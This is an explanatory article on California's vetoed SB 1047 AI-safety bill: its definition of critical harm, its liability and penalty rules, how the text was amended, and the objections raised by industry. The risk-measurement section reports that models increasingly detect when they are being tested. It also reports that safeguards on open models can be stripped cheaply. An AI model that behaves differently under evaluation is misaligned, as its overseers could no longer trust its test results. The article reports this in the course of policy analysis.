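# Why technology companies and investors opposed liability for critical harms in California's SB 1047

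## What would SB 1047 have made developers liable for, and who objected?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required companies that train such models to take care to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the crippling of a power grid, and would have let the state Attorney General sue them for violations. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

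Wiener promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" in his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the startup incubator Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed it.

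### From introduction to veto

The bill's text kept changing during the debate. FastDemocracy's online legislative record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between the bill's introduction on February 7, 2024 and its final passage. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. The Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees approved it in June and early July, and its appropriations committee followed on August 15, on condition of amendments that were added four days later. The bill was amended again on August 22, and the full Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28.

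The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9. Opposition there had grown from one vote to nine, even though the bill had lost some of the provisions that industry disliked most. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he highlighted concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

### What counted as a critical harm

Everything in the bill hangs on the term "critical harm". The enrolled bill, meaning the final text that went to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Section 22602(g) of that text covers harms that a model causes or "materially enables", and sorts them into four clauses:

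- (A) Mass casualties that result when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- (B) Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or do $500 million or more in damage, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
- (C) Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. It must also be conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and specifically a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the solicitation or aiding of such a crime.
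- (D) Other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to the first three.

The section did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". Clause (D) was deliberately open-ended, so a court would have had to decide which harms were as grave as a nerve gas attack or a blackout that did half a billion dollars in damage. The bill had contained the substance of that clause since February, but clause (B) became narrower. In June it covered any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did enough damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing. The requirement that the model conduct the attack or supply precise instructions came later. The section also excluded some harms, such as those resulting from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

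### How a developer would have become liable

SB 1047 would have made developers liable only in connection with "covered models." A covered model was one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a version of such a model fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A company that trained no covered model would not have counted as a "developer" and would have had none of the duties described below.

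Those duties started before training. A developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, build in the ability to shut down the model and any copies under its control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. Section 22603(c) prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer also had to get a yearly outside audit from 2026, submit a yearly statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

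Reasonable care, which replaced "reasonable assurance" in August, is the ordinary negligence standard: the care a sensible party would take in the circumstances. To judge whether a developer had met it, a court would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

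Under the bill, the Attorney General could bring a civil action against a developer for breaching any duty. The bill gave victims of a disaster no new right to sue but left their existing rights unchanged. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarized it in *Guide to SB 1047*, if a developer breaks the rules and fails to use reasonable care, and harm results, the state can seek a fine in proportion to training costs plus damages for the actual harm.

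### The $500 million figure and the penalty

Much of the debate confused the bill's definition of critical harm with its conditions for a civil penalty. The $500 million figure is part of the definition, which describes the risk a developer would have had to guard against. Under section 22606(a)(1), the state could have sought a civil penalty, with no minimum amount of damage, for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

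Suppose a developer releases a model despite an unreasonable risk that it will enable a $500 million attack on the power grid. An attacker uses the model but causes only $3 million in damage, at a single utility. This is not a critical harm, but the penalty is still available if a court finds that the developer's violation caused the damage. A developer that had met all its duties would not face the penalty, even after a $600 million disaster. A late audit report would not trigger this penalty either if it hurt and endangered nobody.

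The ceiling depended on what the model had cost to train. For a first violation it was 10 percent of the market price of the training compute, and for any later violation 30 percent. A model with $100 million of training compute would therefore have exposed its developer to at most

- 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million for a first violation, and
- 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million for a later one.

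For a $1 billion training run, the figures would be $100 million and $300 million. The formula did not include the size of the harm, so the penalty could exceed the loss from a small accident but would be minor next to the damages from a catastrophe. The bill listed damages separately and set no cap on them. It also allowed punitive damages, injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) and attorney's fees. The bill voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed the liability on to customers.

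Wiener and his opponents disagreed about how much of this liability was new. Wiener argued in a July 1 letter that developers were already liable. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer for the August text, likewise says that tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care and makes them pay for foreseeable harm if they do not. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on August 2 that developers' existing liability is limited. The firm wrote that contracts between developers and users govern most software, and that courts defer to those contracts by barring negligence claims for purely economic loss.

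That description fits the victims in section 22602(g) poorly, though it is fair for a business customer who loses money when a program fails. Someone injured by a chemical weapon has usually signed nothing with the developer, and an injury is not a purely economic loss. The firm had a better case on the remedies, because ordinary negligence law has no fine tied to the cost of training, no mandatory audit, and no state official responsible for enforcing a safety protocol before anyone is hurt.

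### What changed between versions

The objectors wrote about different texts, and the differences matter most for what the state could do before any harm had occurred.

| Version | Core duty | 10% / 30% civil penalty | Injunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | Establish that the model lacks a "hazardous capability", or take listed precautions | Share of development cost, excluding labor; no harm required | Only after harm or in response to an imminent risk |
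| July 3 | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Share of training compute cost; available before harm | Could include full shutdown or deletion of the model |
| August 19 and 22 | Reasonable care | Harm or an imminent threat required | Available before harm |
| Enrolled, September 3 | Reasonable care | Share of training compute cost; harm or an imminent threat required | No harm condition |

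The last two rows differ little. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) sets the official digests of the August 22 text and the enrolled bill side by side, and their wording is nearly identical.

Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes the August amendments as narrowing enforcement before harm, because they cut back the Attorney General's ability to seek civil penalties. This is right for penalties, since the amended bill would have let the state fine a developer for an unsafe release only if somebody had suffered harm or the threat was imminent.

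As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) put no harm condition on penalties but allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The legislature's analyses describe the same arrangement in the March and June texts. By August, amendments had reversed these conditions, removing most fines before harm but still allowing lawsuits for injunctions. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on AI risk, confirmed this reading of the August text. A court could order a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continued selling the model, even with no critical harm yet in sight. For a company whose revenue comes from access to one model, an order to suspend sales could easily cost more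 than the fine.

The August text also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that earlier versions would have created, and the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. It partly settled a dispute over who was covered. The February version had no cost threshold. By July there was a $100 million threshold for newly trained models but none for fine-tuned ones, according to a July 19 summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). Andreessen Horowitz objected to that gap on August 2, and the amendments that followed added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

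The firm's other evidence that startups would fall under the bill was weaker. It pointed out that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million, but funding is not the computing cost of a single model. It also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but those figures were totals for training the models from scratch. The threshold applied to operations used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, so the count does not show that any of the three met the definition.

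### The objectors, by date

Google opposed the bill in 2024 along with those listed here. They did not all make the same case.

- April 2024, the March 20 text: the California Chamber of Commerce, in CalChamber (2024), called the requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the matter. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was on record against the same text, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).
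- June 18, the June text: TechNet, another technology trade group, appears as an opponent beside those two in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.
- Summer 2024, a text from before the August amendments: Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" and endanger open-source models, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) reported.
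- August 2, the July text: Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was vague, created new civil liability and unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce.
- By mid-August, a text from before the August amendments: Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech", LAist reported.
- Late August, the amended August text: OpenAI argued that regulation of this kind belonged at the federal level, and made no argument about liability.

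## Was the standard too unpredictable to comply with?

Objectors who called SB 1047 unpredictable argued that its wording was vague, that nobody could measure the risks it covered, and that executives could go to jail for guessing wrong. The August amendments removed nearly all of the jail risk and improved the wording, though important terms remained open to interpretation. No amendment could supply the science needed to measure the risks.

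### Vague words

Under the July text, a developer needed a safety protocol that would "provide reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz criticized the bill for explaining this phrase only by what it did not mean: reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Developers would have had to guess how much less than certainty was enough. The firm accepted that courts could settle the question over time, but it expected companies to hold back until then, during the years when AI development would matter most. It also warned that a vague law with criminal penalties might be unconstitutional.

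The complaint was fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the firm's public campaign. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, the firm had also claimed that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The sentence about certainty, which the firm quoted in its own letter, ruled out that interpretation.

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because developers cannot foresee every harm, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by the think tank Brookings, argued that the old phrase had probably demanded more of developers but had much less legal precedent behind it, so the change would likely make the safety standard less rigorous but more legally certain.

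The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected, in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* in August and again in its *Request for Veto* (2024) on September 6. In both, for example, they said that "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money. They also asked whether, under the reasonable care standard, it could ever be reasonable to release a model if its developer could not rule out that someone would later use it to cause a catastrophe.

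An ordinary phishing campaign falls far short of the enrolled definition, but an enormous one might meet it. Clause (C) could apply if a model ran the campaign with little human oversight and the victims lost $500 million, because fraud is a crime that requires intent. The coalition was right that the definition reached beyond weapons of mass destruction, but the coalition didn't mention the $500 million threshold.

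Reasonable care did not require a developer to eliminate every risk, since the enrolled bill prohibited release only if an unreasonable risk remained. Similarly, a careful driver can have an accident without being negligent. But the bill did not define how much risk of a mass killing is reasonable, and ordinary negligence cases about car crashes and wet floors offer little help.

Some other vagueness complaints mattered less. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the definition of "artificial intelligence" contained undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments" and could cover ordinary tools. Wiener had already answered a similar point from Y Combinator, arguing in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that the thresholds for computing power and cost keep ordinary software out, however loosely a court reads the definition. Y Combinator also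 warned more broadly that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like," as quoted in ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener invited the firm to suggest better language.

Two terms deserved the criticism. The bill did not define "mass casualties," so it was unclear whether an attack that killed four people would count. Clause (D) covered unlisted harms of "comparable severity," a phrase CalChamber had quoted in March when it called the bill's definition of dangerous capabilities too broad. Legislators include such clauses because they cannot list every catastrophe a new technology might cause, but a developer then learns whether an unlisted harm counts only after it has happened.

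### A hard case: the Binance theft

A theft in 2026 shows which of the bill's terms would have caused trouble. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or about October 29. Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) puts the total above $6.3 billion. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that month that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI.

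SB 1047 never became law, so applying it to the theft is hypothetical. The amount stolen was more than 12 times the enrolled bill's $500 million threshold, but that does little to show whether the theft would have been a critical harm under the bill.

If the tool ran on a model below the bill's thresholds, the bill would not apply. If Binance had combined a copy of a covered model with its own software, that copy would be a "covered model derivative," and the developer of the original model could have been held responsible for it.

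Clause (B), on cyberattacks, seems the closest fit, but it requires an attack on critical infrastructure. The California Legislature defined this as systems whose incapacitation or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state." Security includes economic security, so an exchange is not automatically excluded. But the Attorney General would have to show that losing Binance would have such an effect in California, which seems difficult. The model must also have conducted the attack or given precise instructions for it. If Segal is right about the other steps, the answer depends on how much of the attack the hijacked tool carried out.

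Clause (C) does not mention infrastructure, but it requires limited human oversight and conduct that would be criminal in a human. The bill does not specify whose oversight counts. Binance's staff were presumably not supervising the tool when the hackers used it, but the hackers may have been directing it closely. The intent requirement is just as hard to apply. A human employee who moved money on forged instructions, believing them genuine, would not be a thief. It is unclear whether a court should compare the model to that employee or to a knowing accomplice.

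The word "damage" is also open to argument. The New Indian Express' *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026) reports that Binance said it was covering the losses with company funds. That shifts the loss from customers to the company but does not eliminate it. A defense lawyer could also argue that stolen money is not damaged, since the bill's penalty section lists theft separately from harm to property. This defense is weaker under clause (C), which mentions "property loss."

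As for clause (D), the theft was far larger than the bill's dollar threshold, but no one died and no public service failed. The Attorney General might argue that the theft was still a grave harm to public security because the money pays for North Korean weapons, as US agencies have repeatedly warned about stolen cryptocurrency. Clause (B) probably fails, but (C) and (D) could be litigated for years before a court considered whether the developer had breached a duty.

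### Measuring the risk

A developer can understand a law and still not know whether its model is safe. Chamber of Progress (2024) raised this problem on March 11 about the bill as introduced, which called for a "positive safety determination" before training. The group argued that this was effectively impossible because nobody can know what a model will be able to do before it exists. Two weeks later, CalChamber called the requirement a catch-22 because a developer had to train a model to test it, but had to establish that it was safe before training could start.

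The timing problem was real, but a developer could have complied without predicting a model's test results. As introduced, the bill let a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability take a list of precautions instead. The August amendments moved the recording of specific tests from before training to before release, and even CalChamber's *Floor Alert* acknowledged that recent changes had touched on the timing. The enrolled bill still required a written testing procedure before training, so a developer would have had to design tests for a model that did not exist yet. The procedure also had to include a detailed account of how the developer would assess later modifications.

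Meta's Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that companies and governments were still working out which tests to use. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, similarly called the available standards and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped" in an August 7 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She also objected that the bill required firms to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist.

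Lofgren's point about guidance fits the March text better than the final one. The March text required developers to "incorporate all covered guidance," as CalChamber noted at the time, while the enrolled bill only required them to consider it. Her point about the science did not depend on the wording, and she repeated it after the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote on August 19 that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge," while crediting Wiener with great improvements to the bill. On August 30, two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association, made much the same case in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024).

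Wiener replied that the large developers had already promised to do this testing. A later California State Senate press release names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies with such voluntary commitments. This is a good reply to the claim that testing was impossible, but a weaker one to Meta, because a company can promise to run tests without knowing what score a court would regard as safe.

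By late 2026 the tests are much better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

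These results measure what a model can do under test conditions, which may differ a good deal from what happens after release. The institute ran its network test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Tests of knowledge can also overstate how much a model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models in that trial are now more than a year old, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

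Forecasting is harder still. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in November with Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Models also increasingly detect that they may be in a test. The UK institute reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in one alignment evaluation. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, which matters most for harms a model might cause on its own.

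The enrolled bill required developers to judge both a model's capabilities and its risk. Current tests can provide much of the evidence on whether a model is capable of causing a critical harm, at least for cyberattacks. But to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, a developer would also need to know how likely an attack was, how well its safeguards would hold, and how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do. No benchmark provides those numbers, so Meta's complaint is still valid for risk, although it is out of date for capability.

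### Jail for a wrong guess

Earlier versions of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In June 2024 Y Combinator and roughly 140 startups claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). Chamber of Progress made a similar claim in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) was more careful, warning of possible imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities."

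Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false." He wrote on July 1 that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model do not count. Andreessen Horowitz replied that he was "generally correct" but that the precise test in California is willfulness, which means a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts in question. The firm worried that officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise judgments about the size and likelihood of disasters, and might then face prosecution for leaving out a dire outcome, however improbable.

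The firm's own definition undercuts Y Combinator's claim, because an officer who never thought of a particular misuse has no knowledge of it to conceal. An officer who knew of a remote danger and left it out had more reason to worry. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, though some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. Still, the state considered imprisonment possible. From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, a blog post against the bill, quotes a Senate committee's estimate that expanding felony perjury could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration. That is a small sum for California, which suggests that the committee expected very few prisoners.

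The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, but the chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign the annual statement of compliance, and Calvin wrote that existing law on false documents would apply to it. In one of its lesser objections, Andreessen Horowitz had predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certifications useless to readers. Companies still had an incentive to do this, though a weaker one, because the final statement had to assess the nature and magnitude of possible critical harms, in nearly the same words as before.

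### A flexible standard or fixed rules

The complaints about wording and measurement both stem from the choice of reasonable care as the standard. Legislators could instead have written fixed rules, such as a list of required tests with passing scores, which would have let companies check their compliance in advance. But a rule written in 2024 would have specified 2024's tests, and a developer could pass them all while ignoring a danger that everyone in the field had since recognized. A reasonable care standard changes as knowledge improves. Brookings also saw an advantage in letting developers design the details of their own protocols, since they know the technology best.

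The case against the standard is that it works best where courts have seen many similar accidents. American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

If a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent a $500 million loss, the break-even probability is 5 ÷ 500, or 1 percent. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $500,000 and a developer can reasonably do without the safeguard. At 5 percent, the expected loss is $25 million, and leaving it out is negligent. Insurers have the data to estimate the probability of a car accident, but there were no past cases of AI catastrophes. A developer and a jury could therefore honestly disagree about the probability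 by a factor of 50, and the jury would be deciding after the disaster, when the risk looks obvious. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a group of opponents stressed the lack of past cases and took it as evidence that the harms were "entirely theoretical," but it is better evidence that the probability was uncertain.

The four factors in the enrolled bill helped with this problem because they made the quality of a developer's preparation relevant, as well as the outcome. But none was conclusive, so a developer could do well on all four and still lose. The comparison with other developers' protocols also gave little guidance to a company that was ahead of everyone else.

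Fixed rules would not have satisfied the objectors either, judging by their reaction to the one in the bill, a threshold of 10^26 operations. Y Combinator criticized it because the technology was still evolving, and CalChamber called it "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow." In March, CalChamber proposed waiting for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its standards and then considering protocols tied to them. That would have given developers something definite to follow, but they would have had no new duties in California in the meantime.

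A safe harbor would have been a compromise, keeping the flexible standard but presuming that a developer had met it if it took specified steps. Section 22607(d) of the bill did this for the duty to inform staff of their whistleblower rights. A developer was presumed to have met that duty if it posted a notice in its workplaces and made sure that new and remote employees received one too. The bill offered no such presumption for the duty to prevent a catastrophe.

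## Should developers answer for what others do with their models?

Many opponents would have objected to SB 1047 even if every word of it had been clear, because they thought it put liability on the wrong party. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose model.
2. Once other people hold a copy, the developer cannot control what they do with it.
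3. Nobody should have to pay for a wrong that someone else chose to commit.

On this view, the law should punish whoever misuses a model and leave its developer alone.

### Who made the argument

Y Combinator released its letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees on June 21, 2024, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The letter argued that responsibility for misuse belongs to "those who abuse these tools" and not to the companies that built them. Silicon Republic also quotes the letter's warning that developers often cannot predict every application of a model, and that holding them liable for unintended misuse could discourage investment in research.

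The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had been making this argument since the spring. CalChamber wrote in a March 26 letter that liability should rest "with the user who intended to do harm." The coalition repeated the passage in a May 8 letter, published by SIIA (2024), opposing the April 30 version of the bill. TechNet signed both letters and the September 6 veto request from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which made the same argument against the final bill.

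Meta was mainly worried about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. In a June letter, it complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," the Washington Examiner reported. Meta argued that developers would release less software openly if they feared being held responsible for every use, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The company had a lot at stake, since its Llama model had more than 300 million downloads. Google objected to the bill's effect on the business climate, a concern separate from who should be liable for misuse. It told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

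On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz argued that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks, so a law aimed at the technology would add little. It also wrote that the public can examine open models more easily than closed ones, and that the bill gave open models no specific protection.

### Foresight and control

SB 1047 covered a short list of catastrophes and did not require developers to foresee every use of a model. Under negligence law, liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events was not. A developer can recognize that a model with strong hacking skills might help someone attack a power grid without knowing who the attacker will be or which grid they will target.

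Developers can also test for misuse by attempting it themselves. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, work they described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The altered model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, which contributed to the decision to release the models. Such a test is weaker evidence of what people could do with better data and methods several years later, and the coalition was right to worry about that.

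The claim that developers cannot control what others do with their models is mostly false for closed models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, refuse requests and suspend accounts. The claim is mostly true for open-weight models. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The enrolled bill accounted for this difference by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies that the developer controlled.

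A developer controls whether to publish a model, and being unable to recall it afterwards is a reason to take more care beforehand, as a manufacturer would with a product it could never repair. But some developers would then choose not to publish at all. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Chamber of Progress, said that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model." In her August 7 letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Lofgren cited advice that the government should monitor open-weight models for now instead of restricting them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open-source AI, wrote to Wiener the next day that they shared the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

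Wiener replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing." That is true, but Brookings acknowledged that the bill would make open release harder when a jury might find it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restrictions.

Later research suggests that developers keep some influence over a model after they publish it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a prompt, so filtering reduces the risk without removing it.

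### When a model "materially enables" harm

The bill did not make developers responsible for every crime that involved their models. As the California Legislature passed it, a critical harm had to be one that a model caused or "materially enabled." The June text had said only "enabled." The enrolled bill did not define the phrase, but "materially" suggests that a trivial contribution would not count. The bill also excluded harms in three situations:

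- The harm came from information that the model provided but an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.
- Someone combined the model with other software, and the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm.
- The developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable the harm.

An earlier version of the first exclusion covered any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might excuse the developer of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the developer could just as easily have picked up a knife. They narrowed the exclusion to information, but admitted that the new wording was also imperfect, because another advanced AI might have put the information online.

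The wording also left open the harder question of whether the exclusion covered advice assembled from public facts. Much of the help that a model gives an attacker may consist of selecting such facts, putting them in order and explaining why an experiment failed. Each fact might be available in a library even though the combined advice is not. A developer would say that the exclusion applied, the Attorney General would disagree, and the text supports either reading.

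California kept a similar test in SB 53, the narrower law on advanced AI that it enacted in 2025. That law concerns risks that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The engine comparison

In late August, CalChamber compared AI developers to engine makers. It asked readers to imagine that makers of engines above a certain horsepower had to guarantee that nobody would ever use one to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The makers would also be automatically liable for any harm the car did, even if the engine had no defect.

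The companies' objection has some basis in law. Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is usually not liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. The California Supreme Court relied partly on this principle in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), when it rejected claims against makers of pumps and valves over asbestos in other companies' parts. The protection weakens if the maker helped build the final product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let a claim go forward against Google as the maker of a component in a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

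The comparison misdescribed SB 1047, though. The bill required no guarantee and imposed no automatic liability. By the time the coalition first used the comparison, on August 23, the amended text required only reasonable care. A fair comparison would be to an engine maker who knows that an engine could materially help someone kill a large number of people, and sells it without reasonable precautions. Few people would say that this maker had done nothing wrong.

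### Fine-tuning a model on weapons data

The coalition's other example was harder for the bill's supporters. If a company published an open-weight covered model and a stranger fine-tuned it on chemical or biological weapons data that the company never used, who would have had the developer's duties for the altered model?

The answer depended on both the computing power and the cost of the fine-tuning. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so the bill's two thresholds for new models coincide. At that price, three fine-tuners would stand as follows:

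| Spending | Operations | The altered model is | Developer's duties for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10^22 | Read literally, neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative | Nobody |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | A covered model derivative | The original developer |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | A covered model | The fine-tuner |

The first row looks like a drafting mistake. Section 22602(f)(3) defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy altered with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. The June text had no cost condition, so every fine-tune below the computing threshold counted as a derivative and remained the original developer's responsibility. The $10 million minimum makes sense in the definition of a covered model, where it keeps small fine-tuners from becoming developers, but in the definition of a derivative it excludes the cheaper copies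 that the provision was presumably meant to cover.

Cheap fine-tuning is also the most realistic way to misuse a model. The committee's staff cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A leaked and possibly unreliable estimate put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning up to the bill's threshold.

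The mistake probably would not have freed the original developer from liability. The Attorney General could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the attack, because it would have remained a covered model no matter who altered it later. The developer's safety protocol would also have had to assess the risks of fine-tuning, regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost. And a court might have decided that the legislature could not have intended the resulting gap.

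The developer's liability would then depend largely on what the original model contributed. The developer would have a strong defense if the weapons data supplied nearly all the danger and any other open model would have worked as well, but a weak one if the model already contained a lot of information about making pathogens and the fine-tuning merely stopped it from refusing to help. The coalition was therefore wrong to claim that developers would be liable "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties," because those acts affect both causation and reasonable care.

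Its complaint was strongest in the $15 million case. A company that can spend that much on fine-tuning can also afford to test the result, yet the bill left the developer's duties with the company that built the original model. At $40 million, the fine-tuner took on those duties, although the original developer still had to plan for the possibility that others would use its model to create a new covered model.

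### Could victims already sue?

Wiener replied to objectors that people could already sue developers under tort law. According to Consumer Watchdog, he added that the bill could help companies avoid lawsuits by making sure their systems were safe. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that the industry was fighting the bill because "liability is alien to tech."

Andreessen Horowitz argued that contracts and the rule against recovering purely economic loss limit negligence claims, citing *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which a homeowner sued his bank over how it handled his requests to change his loan. That case concerned financial loss between parties who already had a contract, so it does not prevent a negligence claim by an injured stranger or a dead victim's family.

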